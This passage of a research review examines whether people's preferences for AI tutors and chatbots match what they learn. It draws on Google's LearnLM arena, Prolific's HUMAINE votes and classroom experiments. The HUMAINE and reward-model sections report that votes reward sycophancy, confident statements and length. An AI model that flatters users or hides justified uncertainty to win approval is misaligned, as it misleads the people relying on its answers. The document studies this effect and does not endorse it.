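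Of the 31 participants, 21 (67.7%) ranked a facilitative agent first, and the interrogative agents came last. Each style had a plainer version and an "expert" version, whose instructions, drawn from interviews with human coaches, included exploring people's motives and making them feel heard. The expert facilitative agent received 13 first places and the plainer one 8. Only one participant placed the expert interrogative agent first or second, compared with 11 for the plainer one. Participants also ranked the expert interrogative agent last for helping them identify their purpose, although it was instructed to find this out.

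A typical conversation had eight or nine turns with every agent, so conversation length doesn't explain the result. But facilitative agents wrote around 65 to 70 words per reply, while interrogative agents wrote 35 to 41. People cut off 58% and 71% of their conversations with the two interrogative agents before a natural end, compared with under 20% for the facilitative ones. One participant complained that an agent had wandered off the topic, and another said the conversation felt one-sided because a suggestion came only at the end.

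Srinivas and colleagues did not ask which agent people had learned most from, so their study cannot show whether that would have differed from the agent they preferred. The closest evidence is a set of ratings after each conversation. People tended to be more satisfied when they felt an agent had helped them understand and frame their goals. After accounting for the other ratings, the researchers found that people tended to be less satisfied when they felt an agent had helped them explore their motives. The researchers suspect this is because the expert agent, which was unpopular, asked about motives a great deal.

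Other studies are also evidence against a general dislike of questions. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) compared tutoring through questions with tutoring through explanations alone in an experiment with about 400 people. It reports that the questioned group found the session more interesting by 0.38 standard deviations, which would put the average person in that group above about 65% of the explanation-only group. In the programming experiment in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, students rated being questioned as more stressful when the assistant could see their code than when it could not.

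Familiarity may also matter. Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, followed 66 graduate robotics students in Switzerland through three lab sessions. Some used a tutor that only asked guiding questions, while the others used one that made them improve their requests before it answered. The students with the questioning tutor did clearly worse on the programming tasks in the first session, but not in the second or third. In the third session they also improved more between the pre-lab and post-lab tests, though they had started with lower scores and so had more room to improve. They still thought their tutor was less efficient. Someone who compares two assistants once, for ten or fifteen minutes, judges the questioning one when it is probably most awkward to use.

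### When the answers come apart

The English learners are an exception to the pattern in which people prefer direct answers but credit questions with teaching them, because they least enjoyed the version that told them most directly what was wrong. Explicit correction and TeachingCoach both had drawbacks that people could connect with learning. A list of errors is unpleasant to read, but it shows what to fix. A chatbot that makes an instructor talk through a problem is slow, but the instructor can remember having worked something out. In both cases, people could reasonably say they learned from an assistant they would rather not use. Students also spent twice as long with Aida as with ChatGPT and sent it more than three times as many messages, but they seem to have got little in return that felt like learning, so they had no reason to answer the questions about preference and learning differently.

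Judgements of enjoyment and learning can also differ more easily when the assistants are close in quality, as the three versions for English learners were. ChatGPT's lead was so large that most students' answers to the two questions had to match, so their agreement is weak evidence that students treat enjoyment and learning as the same thing.

People may also differ in what they imagine using the assistant for. One English learner would pick one version for studying and another for chatting comfortably. Someone who imagines preparing for an exam will probably choose the assistant they think teaches best, while someone who imagines a relaxed evening of practice may choose a different one.

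These explanations fit the results, but nobody set out to test them. The studies differ in learners, subjects and technology as well as in how closely the answers matched. A direct test could keep the assistants the same and change only the purpose, asking some learners which one they would use the night before an exam and others which one they would use for fun.

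## Google's learning arena: the same conversations judged from two positions

The instructors, language learners and school students in the last two sections all judged assistants they had used themselves. In Google's May 2025 comparison of AI tutors, reported in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, educators chatted with the tutors while playing students, and other educators then read the conversations and judged which tutor did better. Those who chatted ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally for helping them reach their learning goal, but those who read the conversations put Gemini clearly first.

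### How the arena worked

On Chatbot Arena, both models receive the same message at every turn, so a visitor cannot see how each model would have guided a student on its own. Google's LearnLM team, which adapts Gemini for teaching, wanted to compare whole lessons, so in its arena an educator had two separate conversations on the same topic, one after the other.

The team prepared 49 scenarios. Each gave the educator a learning goal, an opening message and a character to play, and gave the tutor instructions on how to teach. In one scenario from an earlier version of the evaluation, a student's Python program miscounts the letters in a sentence. The student wants "a quick fix without doing a lot of work", but the tutor's instructions are not to give away the solution. A tutor that follows them may therefore annoy the student.

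In the first stage, 189 educators played students in 1,333 match-ups without knowing which models they were talking to. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three from OpenAI: o3, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-4o. ChatGPT-4o was the version then running in the ChatGPT app, while GPT-4o was a fixed version from August 2024. In the second stage, 206 educators and teaching experts read the transcripts with the models' names hidden and made 4,306 assessments.

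| | Educators playing students | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| What they judged | Two conversations they had just had | Transcripts of the same two conversations |
| Question about the learning goal | "In which conversation were you better able to achieve your learning goal?" | "Which tutor better helped the student achieve their learning goal?" |
| Task before comparing the tutors | Talking to both tutors | Rating both tutors on 25 aspects of good teaching |
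| Judgements per match-up | 1 | About 3 |

Reviewers also answered the question "Which tutor demonstrated better tutoring?", and the team based its main ranking on their answers.

### A tie for one group and a clear winner for the other

Leaving out ties, reviewers judged Gemini the better tutor in 81.8% of comparisons with GPT-4o, 74.2% with o3, 71.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61.0% with ChatGPT-4o. The team reported results for the learning goal separately, as rankings in charts. Gemini and ChatGPT-4o were level among the educators playing students, while Gemini was ahead among reviewers. A Google Cloud product page says that educators and experts preferred Gemini for its pedagogy and for helping with learning goals. This is true of the reviewers, but on learning goals the educators playing students did not prefer Gemini to ChatGPT-4o.

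The tie is unlikely to be due to a small sample. According to the paper, an average of 6.8 people played each pairing of models in each of the 49 scenarios, which is about 333 match-ups per pairing. The total of 1,333 match-ups is enough for only four pairings, so Gemini was probably one of the two tutors every time. About 333 match-ups would then have been against ChatGPT-4o, and a tie in the ranking means that the educators playing students split about evenly. The margin of error on 333 judgements is a little over 5 percentage points, and somewhat more here because each person judged about seven match-ups. If these educators had favoured Gemini by 61 to 39, as reviewers did on tutoring, the two models would probably not have tied.

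The overall splits don't determine how often the two groups disagreed about a particular match-up. If one group splits 50 to 50 and the other 61 to 39, they could pick the same tutor anywhere from 11% to 89% of the time. The paper gives no cross-tabulation that would narrow this range.

After talking to ChatGPT-4o, one educator wrote, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it," but added, "As a tutor, not good at all!" The LearnLM team thinks the reversal happens because what students find helpful at the time is often not good teaching. One person can also hold both views of the same conversation, as this educator did, and has to choose between them when answering a question about a learning goal. Some of the educators playing students clearly answered as teachers. One preferred Gemini because it "forced me to think for myself much more". Another complained that ChatGPT-4o had given them the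 answers and then said they were ready for a test, when they would not have been.

### The earlier LearnLM evaluation

The LearnLM Team at Google (2024), in *LearnLM*, had used almost the same method five months earlier. LearnLM was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training in following instructions about how to teach. Part of this training used human judgements, but the team asked annotators how well each answer followed its teaching instructions, not which answer they liked. The team then compared LearnLM with three other models in 2,360 conversations:

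| LearnLM compared with | Reviewers' average preference for LearnLM | Educators playing students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +31% | Preferred LearnLM |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +13% | No substantial preference |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11% | No substantial preference |

The percentages measure how strongly reviewers preferred LearnLM on a seven-point scale, not how often they chose it. If +100% means that every reviewer called LearnLM "much better", then +31% is close to an average answer of "slightly better", and +11% is about a third of that.

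The two groups agreed where the reviewers' preference was strongest. About three reviewers read each pair of conversations, so the reviewers gave more judgements than the educators playing students. The educators may have shared the reviewers' weak preferences but given too few judgements for this to show. The 2024 results are therefore weaker evidence than the 2025 tie that the groups really differed.

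In a smaller medical education trial, eighteen medical students talked to LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and nine physicians who taught medicine reviewed the transcripts. The team reports that the students had no decisive preference, while the physicians consistently preferred LearnLM. But the students' strongest preference, for LearnLM as more enjoyable, averaged +9.9%, compared with +6.1% for the physicians' view that LearnLM tutored better. The physicians made about three times as many judgements, which may be why their smaller preference looked more certain, so the reported contrast may not reflect a difference of opinion.

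In the 2024 questionnaire, the educators playing students said which tutor they preferred and, separately, in which conversation they were better able to achieve their learning goal. A cross-tabulation of their answers for the more than 1,000 pairs of conversations would have shown how often preference and progress towards the goal went together, but *LearnLM* gives only averages. Its account is also slightly confused, because it includes answers about "better tutoring", a question missing from the questionnaire printed for this group.

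The team sorted 203 of these educators' explanations for their preferences by theme. Among people who preferred LearnLM, 34% mentioned whether the tutor gave away answers, compared with 19% of those who preferred another model, and 33% mentioned being challenged, compared with 16%. People who preferred another model mentioned conversational style slightly more often (36% against 32%), but a gap that small could be due to chance. So even while playing students, many educators valued a tutor for making them work. Others thought LearnLM took this too far, and one called it "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student clearly needed them.

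### Position, standard and wording

The 2025 reversal has at least three possible explanations. The judge's position may have mattered, since someone who takes part in a conversation notices different things from someone who reads it. The judges may also have applied different standards, because helping a student reach a goal is not always the same as teaching well. The two questions were also worded differently.

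Position matters partly because reviewers reading a transcript did not experience Gemini's delays, although they could see badly displayed equations. Several educators complained that Gemini was very slow, and one reported having "to wait 10mins for a response". Another preferred ChatGPT-4o because Gemini lagged. The team had run Gemini on experimental servers and noticed no such delays with the other companies' models. Some of the educators playing students may therefore have marked Gemini down for a technical fault unrelated to its teaching. The LearnLM team does not consider this when it explains the reversal, although its appendix lists slowness as Gemini's main drawback.

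Readers also have to guess what a participant thought and felt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outside readers' labels for the emotions in written posts with the writers' own labels. Agreement ranged from no better than chance to moderate (Cohen's kappa between 0 and 0.45). It should be easier to see whether a student solved a problem than what the student felt, but a reader still cannot know whether an explanation made sense to the student. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about evaluations of chatbots that recommend products or films. Researchers often have outsiders read old conversations with these chatbots because studies with users cost more.

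Participants and readers sometimes agree. In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024), learners spent 45 minutes discussing an educational video of their choice with an AI tutor. They rated an early LearnLM tutor above Gemini 1.0 on most of seven questions, but the difference was statistically significant only for their confidence in applying what they had learned by themselves. Educators who rated the tutors' replies in the same conversations gave broadly similar results. However, there were only 27 sets of ratings for one tutor and 33 for the other, and the educators answered different questions from the learners.

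The judge's standard may have mattered even more than position in the 2025 arena. Before comparing the tutors, reviewers rated each one on statements such as "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly." This probably encouraged them to judge the learning goal by the same standard. An educator playing a student who wanted an essay written could reasonably say that the tutor who wrote it had best served that goal. But the reviewers' list also included a statement that the tutor "does not withhold information unproductively". Jurenka and colleagues at Google had made their tutor readier to give answers after feedback that earlier versions slowed people down with unnecessary questions.

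The two groups answered differently worded questions. The educators playing students chose the *conversation* in which they were better able to achieve their goal, while reviewers chose the *tutor* that better helped the student. A student can achieve a goal even if the tutor contributed little. Asking about "the student" may also have led reviewers to think about what would be good for students in general.

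Both groups judged the same conversations, so the reversal cannot have come from one tutor getting easier students in one stage. Both groups also consisted largely of educators, so it was not a disagreement between teachers and real students. But position, wording and the preceding task all differed between the groups, as did the people themselves, so the design cannot isolate any of the three explanations.

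The reviewers' answers allow a partial test, because the same people compared the same transcripts on both tutoring and the learning goal. Gemini came first both times, so asking about the goal was not enough to remove its lead among people who had only read the conversations. Reading the conversations rather than taking part in them may have affected their judgement, or they may have kept applying the standard they had just used for tutoring. There may also have been a halo effect, with reviewers who admired Gemini's teaching assuming that it helped the student more.

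Keeping the wording the same would be simple. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), participants in a conversation and outside readers answered the same questions about it. If Google had done this and left out the 25 ratings, any remaining difference would have been much easier to attribute to position.

### Teachers playing students, and Google testing Gemini

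The educators were playing students, and most were probably not learning anything new. Jurenka and colleagues had described the validity of role-playing as questionable, and noted that experts in a subject may not ask a beginner's naive questions. In the 2024 evaluation, reviewers judged that the role-player had followed the scenario in 93% of the conversations, but real students may behave differently. For example, a teacher's idea of a lazy student may be lazier, or easier to win over, than a real one.

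Google was also testing its own model. It wrote the scenarios, partly from uses the Gemini product team had identified, and developed the list of teaching qualities with outside specialists. Before the comparison, it had added LearnLM's teaching abilities to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hiding the models' names prevents reviewers from favouring a brand, but it does not make the criteria neutral. As with the expert ratings of TeachingCoach, high marks may show only that the tutor taught as its developers intended.

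The arena did not test learning, so it cannot show which group was right about the tutors. The LearnLM team says it is still an open question whether good marks for pedagogy lead to better learning. All five models are now out of date, so the ranking no longer helps in choosing an assistant.

### Later comparisons of AI tutors

Later projects use different standards and judges. Turing's *EDU Arena* offers another public comparison of models for education. For Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview*, experienced mathematics teachers identified moments in real tutoring sessions when the student needed either more support or a harder challenge. The researchers had language models respond to 520 of these moments. Models told only to tutor well tended to help too much. This standard is more demanding than a general rule against giving answers, because the right amount of help depends on the student's situation.

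*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to Google's arena, also measured learning. It studied 2,383 adults in paid sessions built around the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Participants took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test without help. Separately, 51 experienced GRE tutors compared lesson plans from different AI models without knowing which model had written each one.

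The experts saw clear differences between the models and tended to favour Anthropic's, particularly its Opus models. The students' test results did not show similarly clear differences. Average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 percentage points across 12 AI tutors, compared with 7.8 for people who watched the videos. Chance alone would produce differences this large between the tutors about three-quarters of the time. Students of one Opus version gained the most, while students of another, Opus 5, gained 12.6 points, near the bottom of the range for AI tutors.

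The tutors may still have differed in how well they taught, since each tutor's average had a margin of error of two to three points. The experts also judged written plans, whereas Google's reviewers read whole conversations. Even so, the experts' clear preference did not correspond to a detectable difference in what students could do an hour later. Before taking the second test, students who used an AI tutor also rated how helpful the conversation had been. Northcutt and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers can check whether those ratings predicted the gains better than the experts' judgements did.

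## What general preference votes reward: the HUMAINE comparisons

The people who judged Google's tutors knew that the tutors were meant to teach. Most preference votes come from people who ask an assistant about whatever is on their mind and then say which answer they liked better. In HUMAINE, a large study of such people, participants answer several questions about the same conversations. The study therefore gives some idea of how much one person's answers to different questions can differ, although none of the questions is about learning.

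### How HUMAINE collects votes

Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for researchers, runs the study. According to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, by June 2026 it covered 51 models and 23,707 people in the UK and US, who had named an overall winner 50,769 times.

In Prolific's *HUMAINE*, each participant sees two unnamed models side by side and sends both the same messages. Following the study's instructions, participants choose any topic relevant to their work, studies, hobbies or daily life. After at least three messages, they pick the better model, or call a tie, on four dimensions: task performance and reasoning, how smoothly the model handled the conversation, communication style, and trust, ethics and safety. They then choose an overall winner.

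Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, analysed an earlier stage of the study with 28 models. In 71.5% of the conversations people were looking for information, so many of them probably did learn something. Participants called a tie only 10% of the time on the overall winner, but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. The researchers handle ties by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

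$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}$$

Here *η* is A's advantage over B, and *ν* reflects how readily people call a tie on that question. For two equally good models, a *ν* of 0.22 gives 10% ties and a *ν* of 3.7 gives 65%. Questions with more ties need more votes to tell two models apart.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow all work at Prolific, which has a commercial interest in the results because it benefits if developers conclude that they need human judges. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists a fee for companies of about 43% on top of what participants earn, and its *Beyond Technical Evals* promotes both HUMAINE and its participant pool to AI developers.

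### One impression behind five answers

Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain why answers to different questions rise and fall together. When Prolific applied it to the five HUMAINE questions, a single factor accounted for 65% of the total variance in the answers. The leading factor would account for about 20% if the five answers were unrelated, and for 100% if each person gave the same answer to all five. A share of 65% corresponds to a correlation of around 0.6 between the answers to a typical pair of questions.

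Prolific interprets this as a halo effect, in which participants mostly record which model they preferred overall, and their answers on the four dimensions partly repeat that preference. If so, a sixth question might add little, even if it were worded very differently.

A pilot study by Petrova and colleagues had already suggested this. In it, 514 Americans completed six everyday tasks, each with a different model, and rated the experience on 30 scales. When the researchers tried to separate "task effectiveness" from "reasoning and understanding", the estimated correlation between them was 1.006. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the ratings could not be used to tell the two apart. The researchers reduced the 30 scales to the four dimensions. One task was to understand a complex topic, day trading, but none of the 30 scales covered how much people felt they had learned.

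A shared factor could also arise without a halo effect. A model that reasons well may also explain itself well, and the answers would then correlate even if people judged each quality separately. The overall winner is meant to sum up the other four answers, so it is bound to correlate with them. Each dimension also combines several qualities. Communication, for example, covers tone, personality, detail and clarity, so people have little chance to distinguish them. To separate a halo effect from a real correlation between qualities, researchers would need an independent measure of at least one quality, such as a check of whether the factual claims were right or, for learning, a test.

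The dimensions also produce different rankings. In the data Petrova and colleagues analysed, xAI's Grok 3 ranked 2nd on task performance and 8th on communication style, while Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked 2nd on handling the conversation and 12th on trust. Some of this is noise, because many models in the middle of the table have nearly equal scores. But small differences that hardly show in one person's answers can add up over thousands of votes, so a question that is largely redundant for individuals can still help compare models.

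### When a dimension contradicts the choice

Prolific also sorted 48,864 votes by how the four dimensions related to the overall choice, and compared how likely people said they were to use the winner again:

| Pattern | Share of votes | Would use the winner again (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep: the dimensions favour the winner, with at most one tie | 42% | 4.52 |
| Focus: some dimensions favour the winner and the rest are ties | 41% | 4.40 |
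| Flip: at least one dimension favours the loser | 17% | 4.27 |

The flips are roughly 8,300 votes in which someone chose one model but said the other was better in some respect. In conversations about health, law or relationships, for instance, people sometimes picked a model even though they trusted the other one more. If the halo effect were complete, there would be no such votes.

Some flips may be careless clicks. The study's automatic checks looked for low effort in people's messages, which doesn't guarantee careful ratings. Prolific found that people who had produced a pattern once were on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to produce it again, but careless people could also repeat a pattern. People's lower willingness to use the winner again is better evidence that many flips were real compromises. The difference of 0.25 points is small, and an ordinary leaderboard doesn't show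 it because reluctant and enthusiastic wins count the same.

### Which features win votes

To find out what people reward, Prolific used language models to score features of each conversation, then tested whether the assistant with the higher score tended to win. It reports the results as *odds ratios*. The odds of winning are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, so an even contest has odds of 1. An odds ratio of 1.28 multiplies the odds by 1.28, which raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 1.28 / 2.28, or 56%. A ratio below 1 lowers the chance of winning.

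The ratios below are for a lead of one standard deviation, a typical gap between two models' scores. They also account for some models being stronger overall.

| Feature on which one side leads | Odds ratio | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with the user | 1.31 | 57% |
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.28 | 56% |
| Relating the answer to the user's situation | 1.21 | 55% |
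| Sycophancy (flattery or unearned agreement) | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.96 | 49% |
| Better-calibrated hedging | 0.91 | 48% |

People reward answers that do what was asked, and flattery gives a smaller advantage. Expressing doubt where it is justified slightly reduces an answer's chance of winning in these comparisons. Prolific concludes that people reward unfounded confidence. People may also want a recommendation and find qualifications unhelpful, even accurate ones.

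Achieving the goal may matter more than the table suggests, because the scores for it were crude. In the data Petrova and colleagues analysed, a language model gave 92.6% of conversations 4 or 5 out of 5 for goal achievement, so scores differed little within most pairs. The features may also predict preferences differently in other settings. Balepur and colleagues separately examined what predicts preferences between step-by-step plans.

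The odds ratio for sycophancy was 1.33 before adjusting for the strength of the models. Prolific attributes the excess over the adjusted figure to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but this explanation seems backwards. If weak models flattered more, flattery would appear more often on the losing side, and the unadjusted figure would be too low. A figure that is too high suggests that models which win more often also score higher for sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with Prolific's statement that the models relying most on flattery are near the bottom of its ranking.

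Prolific also says that substance beats surface by about 2.5 to 1. The ratio compares wins by more effective answers that were neither longer nor more flattering with wins by less effective answers that were longer or more flattering. It leaves out wins by answers that were both more effective and more flattering, so it doesn't mean that substance decided five of every seven votes.

Flattery seems to have little effect on the leaderboard ranking. When Prolific recalculated the ranking without the advantages from sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence, the new order had a correlation of 0.99 with the old one. Flattery is a greater worry in training, because a reward model can learn to score flattering answers slightly higher on almost any request. All assistants could then become more flattering together without changing places on a leaderboard. So far Prolific has found no such trend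 among newer models.

### Why longer answers win elsewhere

The HUMAINE result for length is unusual. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports comparisons of more than 40,000 pairs of answers, collected for the chip company Nvidia. Preferred answers were 8.7% longer than rejected ones on general requests, 10.6% longer on science and mathematics, 19.4% longer on programming and 3.6% longer in languages other than English. On general requests, preferred answers also had 52% more bold text and nearly three times as many headings, though most answers had no headings.

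In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied 10,000 pairs of answers from Arena from June to August 2024. A language model decided which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the researchers compared its decisions with the votes. Their *strength* score is Cohen's kappa multiplied by the share of pairs in which the answers differ on the trait. This is roughly the share of all comparisons that the answer with more of the trait won, minus the share it lost.

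| Trait | Strength in Arena votes |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

The wordier answer won about 16 more comparisons in every 100 than it lost. In another dataset, MultiPref, the strength for verbosity was 0.30 to 0.32 among expert annotators and 0.37 among non-experts. These figures are correlations, so voters may have been responding to some other feature of longer answers.

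People favour confident statements and mark down admissions of uncertainty in both the Arena votes and the HUMAINE comparisons. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), an analysis of 29,347 rated answers, provides some evidence that people also favour formatted answers. It links lists and headings with slightly higher ratings for helpfulness and creativity, and refusals or AI disclaimers with lower ones.

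Differences in measurement probably explain part of the disagreement about length. Wang and colleagues counted characters, whereas Prolific used a verbosity score. Prolific reports that the winner was wordier in only about 15% of votes. The loser cannot have been wordier in nearly all the other votes, because the odds ratio is close to 1. Most pairs must therefore have had equal or nearly equal scores. Such a coarse score could miss modest differences that a character count picks up.

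Longer answers may also win because they contain more information. HUMAINE's verbosity score had almost no correlation with achieving the user's goal, which suggests that the score mainly measured padding. Prolific says that long answers win when their length comes from completeness. This fits participants' comments, which praised some models for depth but criticised the same models for "walls of text". Wang and colleagues also suggest that annotators believed longer answers contained more relevant information.

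The tasks also differed. Wang and colleagues' annotators followed written guidelines to judge a single reply to someone else's request. For programming, they had to consider whether the code had enough explanatory comments, which favours longer answers and may be why the gap was widest there. HUMAINE participants asked their own questions and had to read two answers to every message. But Arena visitors also ask their own questions, and they favoured verbose answers, so the difference in task cannot be the whole explanation. The Arena votes and most of the models in Wang and colleagues' data date from 2024 or earlier. If newer models' answers already include most of what people need, extra words are more likely to be padding.

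Even a small preference for length can have large effects in training. The 8.7% length difference on general requests is about 145 characters, roughly a ninth of the standard deviation in answer length. Wang and colleagues trained an assistant using a reward model trained on the English comparisons, and its answers to three standard sets of test questions became 3.4 to 3.8 times as long. When they instead used a reward model trained on the comparisons in other languages, where the length difference was smallest, answers stayed about the same length.

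### What the conversations leave unexplained

Prolific also tried to predict each overall winner from the conversation. Its best methods were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Having a language model read both answers and pick a winner changed accuracy by about one percentage point, even when the model was also given the person's past explanations for their choices. Prolific also had a language model propose reasons for the votes, then score new conversations for those reasons without being shown which assistant had won. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points, which suggests that the reasons didn't explain the votes, although they had sounded convincing.

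The 66% limit is probably close to the 65% of variance explained by the single factor by coincidence, although Prolific suggests the two are connected. The 65% measures how closely the five answers go together, while the 66% measures how well conversations predict one of them. A predictor that recovered someone's overall impression perfectly should get the overall winner right nearly every time.

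The limit on how accurately votes can be predicted also depends on which models people compare. According to Petrova and colleagues, HUMAINE pairs models when the winner is hard to predict, because those votes are most informative for a ranking. Predictions would be more accurate if strong models often met weak ones. People may also be inconsistent, but Prolific has not yet asked anyone to judge the same pair twice to check. The finding serves Prolific's commercial interest, because the company sells access to human judges. Prolific does not release the conversations from the latest data, so outsiders cannot easily try to improve on its result.

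Models that score well on individual qualities don't always win votes. Prolific reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, earn top marks for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness but finish in the bottom half of its preference ranking. It says people find them careful and clinical and choose the answer that "feels alive". Speed may also matter, because participants watch both answers appear and complained about slow models, as educators did in Google's arena. One exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before answering but led the ranking in Petrova and colleagues' paper.

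Prolific describes such models as more correct and less preferred, but high marks for helpfulness and completeness do not establish that their answers were right. The result does show that people may not choose an assistant designed to score well on a list of desirable qualities.

### Adding a question about learning

If HUMAINE also asked which model had taught people more, the halo finding suggests that many would name the model they preferred. The most informative responses would therefore come from people who named a different one.

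People may rarely prefer one assistant overall but favour the other on a particular dimension. Such flips make up 17% of votes across all four dimensions together, so no single dimension can contradict the overall choice more often than that. In a study the size of TeachingCoach, with 41 people, that rate would produce at most seven contradictory answers. But of the 34 TeachingCoach instructors who preferred one chatbot, 10 (29%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 46%) credited the other with their learning. Judgements of learning may therefore differ from overall preference more often than judgements on HUMAINE's dimensions do, but the sample is too small to be sure.

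HUMAINE's four dimensions are all things that people generally want from an answer, but learning can involve things they would rather avoid, such as the English learners' lists of mistakes. People comparing two explanations of a tax rule might not face this conflict.

HUMAINE's format would make the difference harder to see. As on Arena, both models receive the same messages, which puts an assistant that teaches through questions at a disadvantage. Many people might also rate the models as tied on learning, as they do on trust, because the conversation gave them no basis for choosing.

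The odds ratios describe what wins preference votes, so they cannot show what makes people feel they have learned. Confident answers might also make people feel they have learned more, because confidence makes an explanation easier to take in. Flattery might not, or it might do so by making people feel clever. Prolific could test this by asking a random half of its participants the extra question and calculating the same odds ratios for their answers. If the question came before the overall vote, comparing the two halves would also show whether thinking about learning changes which model people prefer.

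## Whether feeling that one has learned matches test results

Asking people how much they learned is useful for comparing assistants only if their answers are related to what they can do afterwards. In a 2019 experiment in physics classes without AI, students felt they had learned less from the classes that taught them more. Later trials of AI help have had more varied results. Students have overestimated how much an AI tutor helped them, and have also failed to notice a real benefit. In one trial, however, those with access to AI judged its effect about right on average.

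### Lectures and active classes at Harvard

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, ran the experiment in two introductory physics courses at Harvard University. In the twelfth week of each course, they randomly divided the students into two groups for two 90-minute classes. One group had an active class on static equilibrium (the balance of forces on objects at rest), then a lecture on fluids. The other group had a lecture on static equilibrium, then an active class on fluids. All 149 participants experienced both teaching methods, and both instructors used both.

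All students received the same handouts, with sample problems and blank spaces for the answers. In the lecture, the instructor explained the ideas and solved each problem while the students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around asking questions and offering help. The instructor then presented the same full solution. The instructor still spent about half of the active class explaining, so the main difference was whether students had to attempt a problem before seeing the solution.

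At the end of each class, students rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then answered 12 multiple-choice questions. The researcher who wrote the questions had not seen the teaching materials, and the instructors had not seen the questions, so they could not teach to the test.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on tests after active classes than after lectures, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. The average student in an active class would outscore about 68% of students after a lecture, but report less learning than about 71% of them. Chance alone would produce differences this large in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. Students also rated the teaching in lectures more highly and were keener to have all their physics classes in that style, so their preferences agreed with how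 much they felt they had learned but not with their test scores.

Deslauriers and colleagues describe this as a negative correlation between perceived and actual learning, which could mislead readers. They found that average perceived learning and average test scores moved in opposite directions when the teaching method changed. Within each class, the students who felt they had learned most might still have scored best. Perceived learning would then be a fair guide to which students had understood the material but a bad guide to which teaching method to use, and comparing assistants is like comparing teaching methods.

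### Fluency and effort

The researchers attribute much of the mismatch to fluency, because a polished lecture is easy to follow. An earlier laboratory experiment that they cite supports this. People watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Those who saw the awkward lecturer expected to recall less but recalled just as much.

The physics students' ratings are harder to interpret. Those who considered the instructor "effective at teaching" reported about half a standard deviation more learning than those who did not. Once the researchers accounted for this rating, reported learning no longer depended on whether the class was a lecture or an active one. The researchers treat the rating as a measure of fluency, because students in follow-up interviews took it to mean clear explanations, good organisation and a smooth flow. But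 calling an instructor effective is also close to saying that one learned a lot, so a halo effect could link the two answers even if fluency played no part.

Students in the active classes had to struggle with problems they did not yet know how to solve, and they may have taken the struggle as a sign that they were not learning. In interviews with 17 students, 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture, 14 mentioned frustration or confusion, and 10 worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. All but one enjoyed the lecture more. None complained about working in groups, which instructors often assume students dislike.

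Beginners also have difficulty checking their own understanding, because judging an answer to a physics problem takes much the same knowledge as producing one. This alone would make their judgements unreliable without biasing them towards lectures, but it may also make them rely more on how smooth or difficult the class felt. Perceived learning was more closely linked to test scores among students who had started the course knowing more physics, which fits this explanation, though the statistical evidence for this difference was only moderate.

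Deslauriers and colleagues recommend telling students early on that fluency can mislead them. In another course with active classes, the instructor gave a 20-minute presentation on this near the start, including the results of the experiment. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their view of active learning's effectiveness had improved significantly, and 75% said the presentation had helped them feel more favourable towards it. The researchers had no comparison course without the presentation, and they think students can discover the value of active learning during a semester.

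Persuasion can also make students' judgements less useful for comparing methods, because students who have heard that struggling is a sign of learning may give high ratings to a class that is merely confusing. The researchers' other suggestion, that instructors set an exam as early as possible, avoids this problem by letting students compare how much they thought they had learned with how well they did.

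### Why TeachingCoach's users answered differently

The instructors who compared TeachingCoach with GPT-4o mini also tended to prefer the easier option, but more of them said they had learned from the assistant that made them work than from the other. That difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the instructors may not really differ from the Harvard physics students. If they do, the wording of the questions could explain it. The students rated how much they had learned overall, which invites a general impression of how the class went. The instructors had to name something they would use in their next class, which may have favoured ideas they had worked out in conversation.

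The two groups' efforts also had different results, and hard work may feel like failure only when it produces visible mistakes. A physics problem has a right answer, and students who cannot find it know they have failed. An instructor answering questions about their own seminar knows more about it than the chatbot does, and can come away with an idea that feels like their own.

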